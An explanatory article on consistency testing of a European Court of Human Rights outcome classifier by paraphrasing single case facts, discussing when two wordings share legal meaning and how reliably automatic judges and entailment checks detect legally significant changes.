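# Testing whether a legal classifier's prediction changes when one case fact is reworded

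## The classifier, the case facts and the consistency rule

A legal outcome classifier is a model that takes in the text of a court case and returns a probability for each possible outcome, such as the court finding that a state violated someone's human rights. Lawyers could use one to estimate their chances of winning, and scholars could use one to look for bias in past judgments. One way to test such a model is to reword one fact of a case without changing its meaning, leave every other fact alone, and compare the new prediction with the old one. Since the case is the same, the prediction should be too. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran this test on a classifier for cases of the European Court of Human Rights (the Court). The predicted outcome rarely changed when they reworded a random fact, but it changed far more often when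 they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight.

### One case and two predictions

A case fact is one numbered paragraph from the part of a judgment that sets out the circumstances of the case. *Ivanova and Cherkezov v. Bulgaria* (2016) has eighteen of them, paragraphs 5 to 22. Mavruda Ivanova and Ivan Cherkezov lived in a brick house that they had built without a permit on the Bulgarian Black Sea coast. The authorities ordered its demolition, and the two complained to the Court after the Bulgarian courts upheld the order. Paragraph 8 covers Mr Cherkezov's heart attack and the building of the house, paragraph 12 covers the demolition order, and paragraph 16 covers the final defeat in the Bulgarian courts.

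In paragraph 10, Ms Ivanova is out of work for most of the year and earns a little from servicing holiday houses. Mr Cherkezov sold some inherited land for 1,200 levs, and they bought a second-hand car. Fluri and colleagues used this paragraph as the worked example in their instructions to GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI language model that wrote their paraphrases. In one of the resulting versions, Ms Ivanova is "jobless for the majority of the year" and the car is a "pre-owned automobile". The sum and the dates are unchanged.

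Suppose a classifier gives this case a 0.58 probability of a violation with the original paragraph 10 and 0.47 with the reworded one. The two outputs are paired predictions, and the difference between them, −0.11, is the gap. Most classifiers of this type predict a violation when the probability is above 0.5, the decision threshold, so this gap changes the predicted outcome from violation to no violation. A gap that changes the predicted outcome is a flip. A drop from 0.91 to 0.80 would be an equally large gap but not a flip, because both probabilities are above the threshold.

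### From judgments to data

The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that protects, among other things, life, liberty, a fair hearing and respect for one's home. According to the Court's public guide, *The ECHR in 50 questions*, nearly all complaints come from individuals, who can bring them only against states that have ratified the Convention, and only after taking the matter through their own country's courts. A judgment that finds a violation binds the state.

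Rule 74 of the Court's *Rules of Court* (2025) requires every judgment to contain, as separate items, the facts of the case, a summary of the parties' submissions, the reasons in law and the operative provisions. A researcher can therefore give a model only the facts and have it predict the result. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, did this for about 11,500 cases from the Court's public database, using regular expressions (search patterns for text) to extract the list of facts.

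The 7,100 training cases and 1,380 development cases date from 1959 through 2013, and the 2,998 test cases from 2014 through 2018. A test case has on average 45 facts and about 2,600 words, so a typical fact is a short paragraph of about 58 words. The training and development sets contain equal numbers of cases with and without a violation. In the test set, 66% of cases have a violation, roughly the share in the Court's database.

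The yes-or-no version of the task uses a coarse label, which is positive if the Court found a violation of any article of the Convention or its protocols. In *Ivanova and Cherkezov*, the Court found a conditional violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life and the home, but no violation of the protection of property. The Article 8 violation was conditional because the demolition had not yet taken place. The case is labelled "violation" because of the Article 8 finding.

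The word "predict" can also mislead, because the model works from the Court's own account of the facts, taken from the finished judgment. A lawyer who wants a forecast before the judgment does not have this text. This matters less for a rewording test than for a claim about forecasting, because both versions in a pair start from the same account.

### From a list of facts to one probability

The classifier is built on BERT, a type of language model that can process at most 512 word pieces at a time, and most cases are much longer. When Chalkidis and colleagues cut the cases off at that limit, BERT did worse than a rule that always guesses the more common outcome. To address this, they turned each fact into numbers separately and then combined the facts. Fluri and colleagues built their classifier the same way.

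The first level is the encoder, which turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its encoding. Texts used in similar ways tend to get similar encodings. Fluri and colleagues used a ready-made encoder from *LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020), a BERT model trained from scratch on 12 gigabytes of legislation, contracts and court cases in English. It has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and its internal encodings are 768 numbers long. Because the encoder processes each fact separately, rewording paragraph 10 changes only that paragraph's encoding.

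The legal text used to train the encoder included 12,554 of the Court's cases from the same public database, more than the whole 2019 dataset contains. It therefore probably included the original wording of most of the test cases, but not the paraphrases, which had not yet been written. A reworded fact may differ from its original both in its words and in whether the encoder was trained on them.

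The second level is the head, the only part that Fluri and colleagues trained themselves. It has a self-attention layer and a linear layer. The attention layer gives every fact a score and converts the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the case. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, write out these steps for a more recent legal classifier that weighs sentences instead of facts. The weighted average of the encodings then serves as a single representation of the case.

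The linear layer multiplies each number in that representation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the log-odds of a violation, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of a violation. The threshold probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, where the evidence for and against a violation balances. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to log-odds of about +2.2 and −2.2.

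In its simplest form the whole head fits on one line:

log-odds = b + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

Here b is the constant, aᵢ is the attention weight of fact i, and eᵢ is the evidence in fact i, meaning the number the linear layer would produce from that fact's encoding alone, without b. A paraphrase of fact 10 can change the total in two ways. It can change the evidence, e₁₀. It can also change the score of fact 10 and therefore its weight, a₁₀, which shifts every other weight slightly because the weights must add up to 1.

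The choice of fact matters because a rewording moves the prediction more when the fact carries more weight. If 45 facts share the weight equally, each gets about 0.022. With the weights held fixed, a rewording that changes the evidence in one of them by a full unit moves a prediction of 0.500 to about 0.506. If the fact has a weight of 0.40, the same change moves the prediction to about 0.60.

### How well the classifier predicts

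On the test set, Fluri and colleagues' classifier has an accuracy of 0.816, the share of all cases it gets right. Its precision is 0.814, so about 81% of the cases in which it predicts a violation had one. Its recall is 0.933, so it identifies 93% of the cases in which the Court found a violation. Its F1 score is 0.869. This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low.

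These figures make the classifier look better than it is, because two thirds of the test cases are violations. Always predicting "violation" would give an accuracy of 0.66 and an F1 score of about 0.80. The four figures also determine, up to rounding, how many errors of each kind the classifier makes. The approximate counts per 1,000 test cases are as follows.

| | Classifier predicts a violation | Classifier predicts none | Total |
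|---|---|---|---|
| Court found a violation | 613 | 44 | 657 |
| Court found none | 140 | 203 | 343 |

The classifier misses few violations, but it wrongly predicts a violation in about 41% of the cases where the Court found none. It leans towards "violation" even though the training set was balanced. This lean matters when interpreting any difference in how often predictions flip in each direction.

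The F1 score of 0.869 is not comparable with the 0.820 that Chalkidis and colleagues reported for their best model in 2019, because theirs is a macro-average, the mean of the scores for the two outcomes. Calculated the same way from the counts in the table, the score for Fluri and colleagues' classifier is about 0.78. It is unsurprising that this classifier is somewhat weaker, since the 2019 team also adjusted the encoder to the task, while Fluri and colleagues left it unchanged to save computing power. A middling classifier is adequate for a test of consistency, but its results should not be taken for those of the best available system.

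### The consistency rule

The idea behind the test is more general than paraphrase. Let f be a model, x₁, x₂ and so on its inputs, and y₁, y₂ and so on the true answers, which nobody needs to know. Suppose a person can check that the inputs stand in some relation P, and that whenever they do, the true answers must stand in some relation Q. A model that always gave the true answers would satisfy Q as well. Fluri and colleagues therefore require of the model:

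P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In forecasting, for example, if one question asks whether an event will happen and another asks whether it will not (P), the two probabilities must add up to 1 (Q). Another experiment used descriptions of people awaiting a bail decision. Making a suspect's criminal record worse should never turn a refusal of bail into an approval.

The simplest consistency rule covers paraphrase and is called invariance. If two versions of a case differ only in the wording of one fact, and that fact means the same in both, the answer should be the same. The true answer in a human rights case is yes or no, but the classifier returns a probability, so the tester has to decide what counts as the same output. A strict tester would require equal probabilities, while a lenient one would require only that both fall on the same side of the threshold.

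Fluri and colleagues test consistency, even though the dataset has a correct label for every case, because they wanted a way to test systems that are better than people at a task. When such a system disagrees with a human expert, the disagreement no longer shows which of them is wrong. Their main example was chess engines. An amateur cannot judge an engine's evaluation of a position, but can see that the position and its mirror image should get the same one. Outside games they found few such systems in 2023, so they added forecasting and law, where the right answer is hard to establish for other reasons. Lawyers disagree, appeal courts overturn rulings, and some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if free.

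This motive applies only partly to the Court's cases. They have labels, which were used to calculate the accuracy of 0.816. But a label records what the Court held, which may not be the right answer, and courts can disagree about that. For example, Bulgaria's highest administrative court upheld the order to demolish the house in Sinemorets before the judges in Strasbourg objected to it. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the model reached it on sensible grounds. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (2026) studied models on a newer set of the Court's cases and found that the passages that accounted for predicted violations differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave. A pending case has no label, but anyone can still reword one of its facts and check whether the prediction changes.

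### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had met the same difficulty long before. A tester normally needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, but many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new tests from old ones instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal that from c to a. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug.

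Fluri and colleagues present their checks as an instance of this method. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes that the method is attractive for language models because a tester can state a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs without paying anyone to label them. Terragni's group collected 191 such relations from research on language processing, including the rule that paraphrasing an input should leave the output the same. They used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of three language models, and the models broke the expected relation in 18% of tests on average.

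In the shortest-path example, swapping the start and end of a route is mechanical, and P holds by construction. A paraphrase may unintentionally change the meaning, in which case the two answers can legitimately differ. Terragni's group examined 937 of their apparent failures by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. Some of the false alarms came from rewordings that had changed the meaning, and others from outputs that differed but were both acceptable. With court cases, the person checking P also has to know which differences in wording matter in law.

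## When two wordings of a fact have the same legal meaning

Before comparing two predictions, a tester must confirm that both versions of the fact mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to keep "the exact same information" and the same formal style, then checked by hand that each reworded fact was "semantically unchanged". They did not define that phrase, and they conceded that they may have missed paraphrases that could be read as describing different events. Whether two wordings mean the same thing is harder to judge in a legal text than in ordinary prose, because one small word can determine who was responsible or which rule applied.

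### Two conditions for a valid paraphrase

A paraphrase is valid if the two wordings are true in exactly the same situations, given the other facts of the case, and support the same legal findings.

The first condition is a strict version of ordinary sameness of meaning. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, count two sentences as paraphrases only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. To apply this, a tester looks for a situation in which one wording is true and the other false. In an invented example, "The applicant owned a flat and a garage" entails "The applicant owned a flat", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because the applicant may have had no garage. The shorter sentence is therefore not a valid paraphrase.

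The second condition is needed because some words have a different meaning in law than in everyday language. In *JUDGEBERT*, a study of simplified insurance contracts in Quebec, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) call this "legal meaning". In everyday language, "automobile" and "vehicle" are interchangeable. In Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. An insurance policy that covers "vehicles" therefore provides different cover from one that covers "automobiles".

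The consistency rule requires only that the right outcome of the case stay the same, so a rewording that raised the price of the applicants' car by one lev would pass. But to be sure that the outcome stays the same, the tester would have to decide the case, which the test was designed to avoid. A careful reader can check whether two sentences are true in the same situations without deciding the case.

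People's everyday judgments of paraphrase are looser than this. Gold and colleagues (2019; also a chapter of Kovatchev's 2022 thesis, *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*) asked crowdworkers whether the sentences in each of 520 pairs had approximately the same meaning and, in a separate task, whether one made the other true. In 64% of the pairs judged to be paraphrases, each sentence entailed the other. In 28% the entailment ran in one direction only, and in 8% there was none. A manual check for "unchanged" meaning could therefore let through many pairs with entailment in only one direction unless the checker is given a stricter instruction.

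Kovatchev's thesis also contains two news sentences that their source collection labels as paraphrases, though they differ in ways that could matter to a lawyer. In one, a federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale orders a man held without bail. In the other, a federal judge does so on Wednesday. A magistrate and a judge can hold different offices, and the day could matter a great deal under the Convention, which requires the authorities to bring a detainee "promptly" before a judge or similar officer.

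### Similar is not the same

*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), a competition for programs that score how similar two sentences are, used a scale from 0 to 5 that helps to distinguish sentences with the same meaning from sentences that are only related. Two sentences score 1 if they only share a topic, such as a woman playing the violin and a young lady enjoying the guitar. They score 2 if they share some details but are not equivalent, as when birds fly out of a nest in one sentence and into it in the other. Two phrases can even use exactly the same words and differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019).

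A summary that drops an important detail scores 3. In the example, John says in one sentence that he is considered a witness but not a suspect, and in the other that he is not a suspect anymore. The second sentence omits that he is a witness and adds that he used to be a suspect. Either change could matter in a case about a police interview. Beauchemin and colleagues list omission as one of four types of legal error and give the example of a simplified clause that leaves out the maximum payout.

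A score of 4 allows unimportant details to differ, such as whether two boys playing video games are on a couch. This is too lenient for a court case, because nobody can tell which details are unimportant until they know what the dispute is about. Only a score of 5, complete equivalence, meets the first condition.

### The printed example, phrase by phrase

The worked example in Fluri and colleagues' prompt has three rewordings of paragraph 10 of *Ivanova and Cherkezov*. All three keep the amounts and years.

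| Original | Rewording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "another village" | "another town" (third version) | True in different situations |
| "several plots" | "numerous land plots" (first), "a few different plots" (third) | True in different situations |
| "shares of" the plots | "portions of" the plots (third) | Ambiguous, could matter legally |
| "inherited" | "was handed down" (second) | Ambiguous, could matter legally |
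| "The applicants used the money" | "These funds were then spent" (second) | Omits who bought the car |
| "during" late spring and summer | "throughout" (third) | Suggests steadier work |
| "first applicant" | "primary petitioner" (first), "initial petitioner" (third) | Leaves the Court's usual vocabulary |
| "unemployed" | "without a job" (first), "jobless" (second) | None in this case |
| "second-hand car" | "used automobile" (first), "pre-owned automobile" (second) | None in this case |

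The change from village to town is the clearest error. It also changes another fact, because "another town" implies that Sinemorets is a town, whereas the Court describes it as a village in paragraph 5. This could have had some legal weight, since the applicants argued that the authorities had long known about the house, partly because Sinemorets was a small village.

"Numerous" suggests more plots than "several", and "a few" suggests fewer, so they cannot both be equivalent to "several". Replacing "several" with either has little practical effect, since the total price is fixed and the number of plots adds little information about how much money Mr Cherkezov had.

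"Portions" can change the legal meaning, because a share of a plot is a fraction of the ownership of the whole, while a portion can be a physical piece of it. This difference matters elsewhere in the same case. Ms Ivanova owned 484.43 of 625 shares in the plot under her house, and under Bulgarian law she generally needed the other co-owners' assent to get a building permit. "Handed down" can also change the meaning, because it may include gifts from living relatives as well as inheritance. The Court distinguishes inheritance from other transfers in paragraph 7, where it records that Ms Ivanova inherited one sixteenth of the plot from her father and received a much larger part by transfer from her mother.

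Replacing "applicant" with "petitioner" does not change the facts, because it is still clear who is meant. But "applicant" is the Court's standard term for a person who brings a case, and the other paragraphs still use it. Beauchemin and colleagues would count this as a consistency error, in which a writer replaces a legal term in some places but not in others. A test that rewords only one fact produces this error whenever it replaces a recurring term. "Primary" and "initial" are also poor substitutes for "first", which only gives the order in which the Court lists the applicants. "Primary" suggests rank, and "initial" suggests that someone else came later.

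None of the three versions fully meets the strict standard, although the first comes close. Yet all three probably support the same findings. The Court based its Article 8 finding on the lack of a procedure in which a tribunal could weigh the demolition against the applicants' personal circumstances. It held that anyone at risk of losing their home should have such a procedure, whether or not they belong to a vulnerable group, so a few more plots of land would not have changed the finding. If a classifier changed its prediction on one of these versions, the change would still probably be an error, but the tester would need a legal argument to show it. The strict standard therefore better suits the aim of Fluri and colleagues, who wanted every violation they found to be a real error, even if that meant finding fewer.

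### Kinds of wording that carry legal meaning

In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, and most of the edits reverse or otherwise change the sentence's legal force. The edits swap "must" and "may", "insurer" and "insured", "before" and "after" or "all" and "some", multiply an amount by ten, or drop a negation. On average, 93% of the distinct words in an original sentence and its edited version appear in both, and automatic similarity scores barely change. No lawyers rated the edits, so the claim that they change the law rests on Baral's own judgment, though this is hard to dispute when a "not" is removed.

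Case facts mostly report events, while statutes set rules, so rewording facts has some pitfalls of its own. The paired sentences in quotation marks below are invented.

**Claims and findings.** "The applicant claimed that the guards had beaten him" and "The applicant stated that the guards had beaten him" are true in the same situations, since both report only what he said. But "claimed" hints at doubt, so a cautious tester keeps the original verb. "The applicant admitted" would be worse, because it implies that what he said is true and counts against him. "The guards had beaten the applicant" is not a valid paraphrase, because it turns an allegation into a finding. Paragraph 8 of *Ivanova and Cherkezov* marks several statements as claims. The couple moved to Sinemorets "allegedly" because they could no longer afford Burgas, and "according to the Government" there was evidence that building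 work continued until 2009. Removing these markers would present points the parties may have disputed as settled.

**Obligation and permission.** "The authority had to demolish the house" states an obligation, while "The authority could demolish the house" states a permission. The difference mattered in the real case because Bulgarian law left the authorities no discretion over illegal buildings like this one, and the Court objected to applying an absolute rule to a person's only home. If the authorities had been free to spare the house, the applicants might have had the review they lacked. Negated forms are also easy to confuse. "Need not" removes a duty, while "may not" usually imposes a prohibition.

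**Quantities and dates.** "The sale brought in about 600 euros" can be true when "The sale brought in 614 euros" is false, but few findings would depend on the difference. A vague date can matter more. The applicants rebuilt their house in 2004–05, too late for a Bulgarian amnesty that covers certain buildings constructed before 31 March 2001. Saying that they rebuilt it "in the early 2000s" would no longer rule out the amnesty. Changing "2012-14" to "between 2012 and 2014", as the first printed version does, is harmless.

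A rewording can change the legal meaning of a fact by leaving out who did something. "The applicant was struck by an officer during the arrest" is a valid passive version of "An officer struck the applicant during the arrest". Without "by an officer", the sentence would also be true if a bystander had struck him. Since applicants can bring complaints only against states, the omitted phrase may contain the fact that makes the state responsible. The second printed version also omits the buyers of the car, though that hardly matters there.

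**Terms with no exact synonym.** Replacing "home" with "property" in "The authorities ordered the demolition of the applicants' home" changes the sentence's legal meaning. In *Ivanova and Cherkezov*, the house was home to both applicants because they had lived there for years, but only Ms Ivanova had legal rights to it. In paragraph 9, Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation "refused to admit" an appeal for examination. Replacing this procedural term with the plainer "dismissed the appeal" would suggest that the court had fully examined the appeal and rejected it. Leaving such terms unchanged is safest.

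### Why equivalence depends on the legal question

Whether a difference between two wordings matters depends on what the reader wants to know. In *C-STS* (2023), a project on measuring similarity, people rate how similar two sentences are with respect to a stated condition. Two sentences about different types of guitar are mostly equivalent if the condition is which instrument someone is playing, but not if it is the type of guitar. When comparing two wordings of a fact in a court case, the condition is the legal question.

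Suppose a paraphrase of paragraph 10 changes "Her only source of income comes from servicing vacation houses" to "She earns income from servicing vacation houses". The new wording allows for other income, but this makes no difference to the property claim as the Court decided it. The Court held that the protection of property does not require an individual assessment of each demolition, and it treated as crucial that the couple had knowingly built without a permit. The Government had argued that the applicants' property transactions showed that they were not so badly off, but the Court did not rely on this argument.

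If the same paragraph appeared in a case about a court fee, the word "only" could decide the outcome. According to *Unlocking Justice*, an article on litigation costs, the Court commonly treats such costs as a limit on access to a court, which is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6. The limit must be proportionate, so what the person can afford matters. In *Kreuz v. Poland* (2001), as summarised by the legal research service Lexploria, the Court criticised the Polish courts for judging a man's finances by what he might earn rather than by the facts he had supplied.

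The classifier's label in the central experiment is positive if there is a violation of any of the 66 articles and protocols that Chalkidis and colleagues counted in the Convention system. The tester therefore has to check a paraphrase against every complaint in the case, and has to look the complaints up elsewhere in the judgment because the classifier's input does not include them. *Ivanova and Cherkezov* has three complaints, concerning the home, property and the lack of an effective remedy, and a paraphrase has to be harmless to all three.

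Even trained readers disagree widely about whether two wordings have the same legal meaning when they have no specific legal question to answer. Beauchemin and colleagues had five law students rate from 1 to 10 how well simplified versions of 297 insurance texts kept their legal meaning. The students saw each text without the rest of the contract, and their scores agreed only about 26% of the time. Baral reanalysed the ratings and found that the gaps were large, even allowing for how hard it is to agree exactly on a ten-point scale. Three students averaged around 7.6 and the other two around 4.3, and for 63% of the texts the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the stricter students may have drawn on context and case law that the texts did not contain.

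## Producing paraphrases with a language model and checking them

A test on hundreds of cases needs thousands of paraphrases, so testers usually generate them with a language model and then remove those that change the meaning. Generating them takes little effort, but checking them is harder because some common automatic checks give almost the same result when one legally decisive word changes, and people take a long time to read them carefully.

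### The 2023 procedure

Fluri and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. In their prompt, they first told the model to answer "as precisely and truthfully as possible while coming up with creative ideas". They then asked for several paraphrases that kept exactly the same information and formal style, in a numbered format that a script could read. The prompt's only worked example was the three rewordings of paragraph 10 of *Ivanova and Cherkezov*. The model wrote three paraphrases of each fact, and the researchers checked them by hand.

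Parts of this prompt may have encouraged changes of meaning. Its request for creative ideas works against its request for exactly the same information. Language models also tend to imitate the demonstrations in their prompts, and this demonstration changed a village to a town. Asking for three versions in one reply pushes each version to differ from the earlier ones, and the last version in the demonstration differs most from the original. The paper does not compare prompts, so it is unclear how much any of this mattered.

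The paper also gives few details of the manual check, which must have been a large job. Each of the 500 cases had 30 paraphrases of randomly chosen facts and three of the fact with the most weight, for a total of about 16,500. Checking them all at one minute each would take 275 hours. The paper does not report how many people did the checking, whether they had legal training, how often they disagreed, whether they knew the classifier's predictions or how many paraphrases they rejected.

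The rejection rate matters because no checker catches every invalid paraphrase. Suppose a model writes 100 paraphrases, 20 of them invalid, and the checkers catch 16 of those. Of the 84 that remain, 4 are invalid, or nearly 5%. If only 2 in 100 were invalid, checkers who caught the same share would leave about 0.4% invalid. The reported rejection rate would be 16% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so a reader could tell the two cases apart.

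Paraphrases from newer models also need checking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. They discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then filtered the rest with a judge model, which is a language model prompted to decide whether two texts mean the same, and an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions.

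Even a 92% validity rate may be too low if the model under test rarely changes its answer. If a classifier flips on 3% of paraphrases and 8% of the paraphrases are invalid, the invalid ones could account for every flip. Faghih and colleagues' results on school mathematics problems may reflect this problem. They counted how often a model's usual result across the paraphrases differed from its result on the original question. When they added GPT-5 as a second judge model, this rate hardly changed for the unstable Llama-3 8B (13.7% to 13.1%), but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The lower rates correspond to at most 30 questions, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

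The number of paraphrases approved also depended on the judge model. Each problem had an average of 8.44 paraphrases with one judge model, 7.30 when GPT-5 also had to approve them, and 4.37 when the second judge was GPT-5.4-mini instead. A statement that paraphrases "passed an automatic check" therefore means little unless it includes the model and the prompt.

### How strongly each check reacts to a legal change

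Baral built *LEXFLIP*, a set of small edits to Quebec statutes, to test whether automatic checks detect a change in the law when most of the words stay the same.

For each original sentence *s*, Baral scored three pairs: the sentence with itself, the sentence with its edited version *s′*, and the sentence with an unrelated one, *u*. If m is the score that a check gives to a pair, the margin is

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

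The margin is the amount by which the legal edit lowers the score, divided by the difference between the scores for an exact copy and an unrelated sentence. It is 0 if the edited sentence scores the same as an exact copy, and 1 if it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. For example, one similarity measure gave average scores of 1.000 to exact copies, 0.982 to edited sentences and 0.193 to unrelated ones, so its margin is 0.018/0.807, or about 0.022.

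| Check | Margin | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of encodings (seven versions) | 0.022 to 0.039 | Almost any change to a single word |
| Judge model giving a score from 1 to 10 | 0.370 | A changed word that seems minor beside the overall message |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.670 | Legal terms that are synonyms in everyday language |
| Script comparing names, numbers and negations | No figure | Swapped roles, such as who struck whom |
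| Review by lawyers | No figure | Points on which lawyers themselves disagree |

The similarity measures all scored the exact copy above the edited sentence every time, but the gap was so small that no sensible cut-off would separate a valid paraphrase from a sentence that reverses the law. They are still useful for removing paraphrases about something else entirely.

Two-way entailment did best, but Baral cautions that its high margin may come from training. The edits are mostly negations, swaps of "must" and "may", and changes of quantity, which are close to the examples used to train entailment models. Baral also cautions that the test included no valid paraphrases, so a check that gave every reworded sentence the lowest possible score would have a perfect margin of 1 but be useless for checking paraphrases.

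An entailment check may reject valid paraphrases. Baral's model gave sentences from the French statutes an average score of only 0.780 when each was paired with itself. Faghih and colleagues required 0.75 in both directions, but they used a different model on English questions. For Baral's model and the French statutes, that cut-off would be close to the average score of an exact copy. Testers need to set the cut-off separately for each model and type of text.

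The margin also depended on the type of edit. Averaged over thirteen scoring methods, it was 0.333 for a dropped negation but only 0.035 for a swap of "insurer" and "insured". The equivalent swap in a case fact would turn "The officer struck the applicant" into "The applicant struck the officer". A script that only compares lists of names would also fail to detect this swap, because both sentences contain the same words.

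The judge model in *LEXFLIP* scored sentences with a changed legal meaning too high, giving them an average of 6.69 out of 10. Changing "must" to "may" lowered the score to 4.72, but changing "may" to "must" left it at 8.02, even though both edits change the law. The margin also depended heavily on the prompt. It was 0.421 when the prompt closely followed the law students' scoring rules and 0.687 when Baral replaced them with a bare instruction. The students' rules deduct one point per error, so a single fatal error lowers the score only slightly.

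### One changed word in a rewritten passage

Baral changed one detail and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. A paraphrase of a whole case fact changes nearly every phrase, so there are more places where an error could go unnoticed. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested whether judge models are worse at detecting an error when so much of the wording changes.

The audit used 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words, each with one planted error. Forty errors changed how certain or possible something was, 29 changed a frequency or quantity, such as "some" to "all", and 11 changed the precision, such as "roughly" to "exactly". Four judge models checked each passage under three conditions. In the first, the passage was unchanged apart from the error. In the second, another call to a language model had reworded all the other sentences, but the sentence with the error kept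 its exact wording. The third used the reworded passage and added a checklist to the prompt. The judges should have rejected every passage, so every approval in the table is a mistake.

| Judge model | Error only | Other sentences also reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
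| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewording the other sentences raised the false approval rate by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge model. Rewording did not remove a false approval in any passage. The checklist then lowered the false approval rate by 24 to 76 points.

In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit when it was the only change. When the rest of the passage also changed, it approved the text and called the change from "often" to "always" minor. With the checklist, it rejected the same text and cited the change of frequency.

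The checklist covered factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and cause. The judge model also had to reject any text that added or dropped a claim, even if the topic and gist were the same. This may explain why the checklist helped here, while the more detailed scoring rules lowered the margin in *LEXFLIP*. A single change was enough for rejection under Kaliutau's checklist but led to only a small deduction under the scoring rules.

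Kaliutau also reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible further change of meaning in 20. These changes were additional reasons to reject the passages, so they don't excuse the false approvals. But they mean the audit measured the effect of a loose rewrite, including its side effects, rather than the effect of rewording alone. Five of the eight planned comparisons also missed the audit's own standards for complete data or correct answers on control texts, though the direction of every result would stay the same whatever the missing answers were.

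The checklist is a good way to find suspicious paraphrases, but the audit did not test whether it also causes judge models to reject valid ones. The acceptable texts in the audit all differed from the original only in the heading. GLM accepted 74 of 78 of these without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, so the checklist may make it somewhat stricter.

A paraphrase of a case fact can lose a small but important word, such as "allegedly" or "only", even if its other changes are harmless. A judge model may accept the paraphrase because the paragraph still tells the same story, even though the fact has changed. Judge models can also be too lenient with very free rewrites. *SPARTA* (2025), a project on paraphrased instructions for image models, found that judge models often accepted paraphrases that were far too long or read like riddles.

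### Valid paraphrases that do not sound like the Court

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a fact but not sound like a judgment. In the worked demonstration, one version says that Ms Ivanova "rests her financial reliance solely on" servicing holiday homes. The classifier was trained on facts written in the Court's style, and its encoder had probably seen many of the original paragraphs. Such a rewording changes both the style and the phrasing, so if the prediction changes, the classifier may be reacting to the unusual style rather than to any particular phrase.

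The distinction does not affect the consistency rule, but it matters to users. Lawyers who type in a client's story in their own words have good reason to worry about sensitivity to odd phrasing, while scholars who only give the classifier text from published judgments have little.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives an example in which the score from a guard model, a classifier that screens text for harmful content, fell from 0.98 to 0.61 when "That's a great point." was reworded as "Boom! That's the truth." The rewording mostly changed the tone, but it also changed the meaning slightly, because a great point need not be true. Everyday examples of "the same meaning in another style" are often not strictly equivalent.

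The wording of the prompt affects style too. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a project on predicting Indian court decisions, includes a prompt for "paraphrasing" facts by explaining the case to clients in simple language without jargon. This suits its purpose but would be a poor choice here because it moves the text away from legal style. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) prompted for five versions "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". Avoiding negations in a case fact could turn "The police did not inform him" into "The police failed to inform him", which hints that they had a duty to inform him.

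One remedy is to generate paraphrases with several models. If only one model's paraphrases change the classifier's predictions, that model's style is a likely cause. If paraphrases from several quite different models change the predictions in the same cases, the classifier is probably sensitive to wording more generally. This evidence is weaker if the models share the same stylistic habits, as models trained on similar text may.

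Paraphrases by people who know the Court's drafting style would be a better comparison. Hiring lawyers to write 16,500 paraphrases would be too expensive, but a few hundred would be enough to see whether predictions flip much less often than with machine-written versions. Human writers also make mistakes, so their paraphrases need the same checks.

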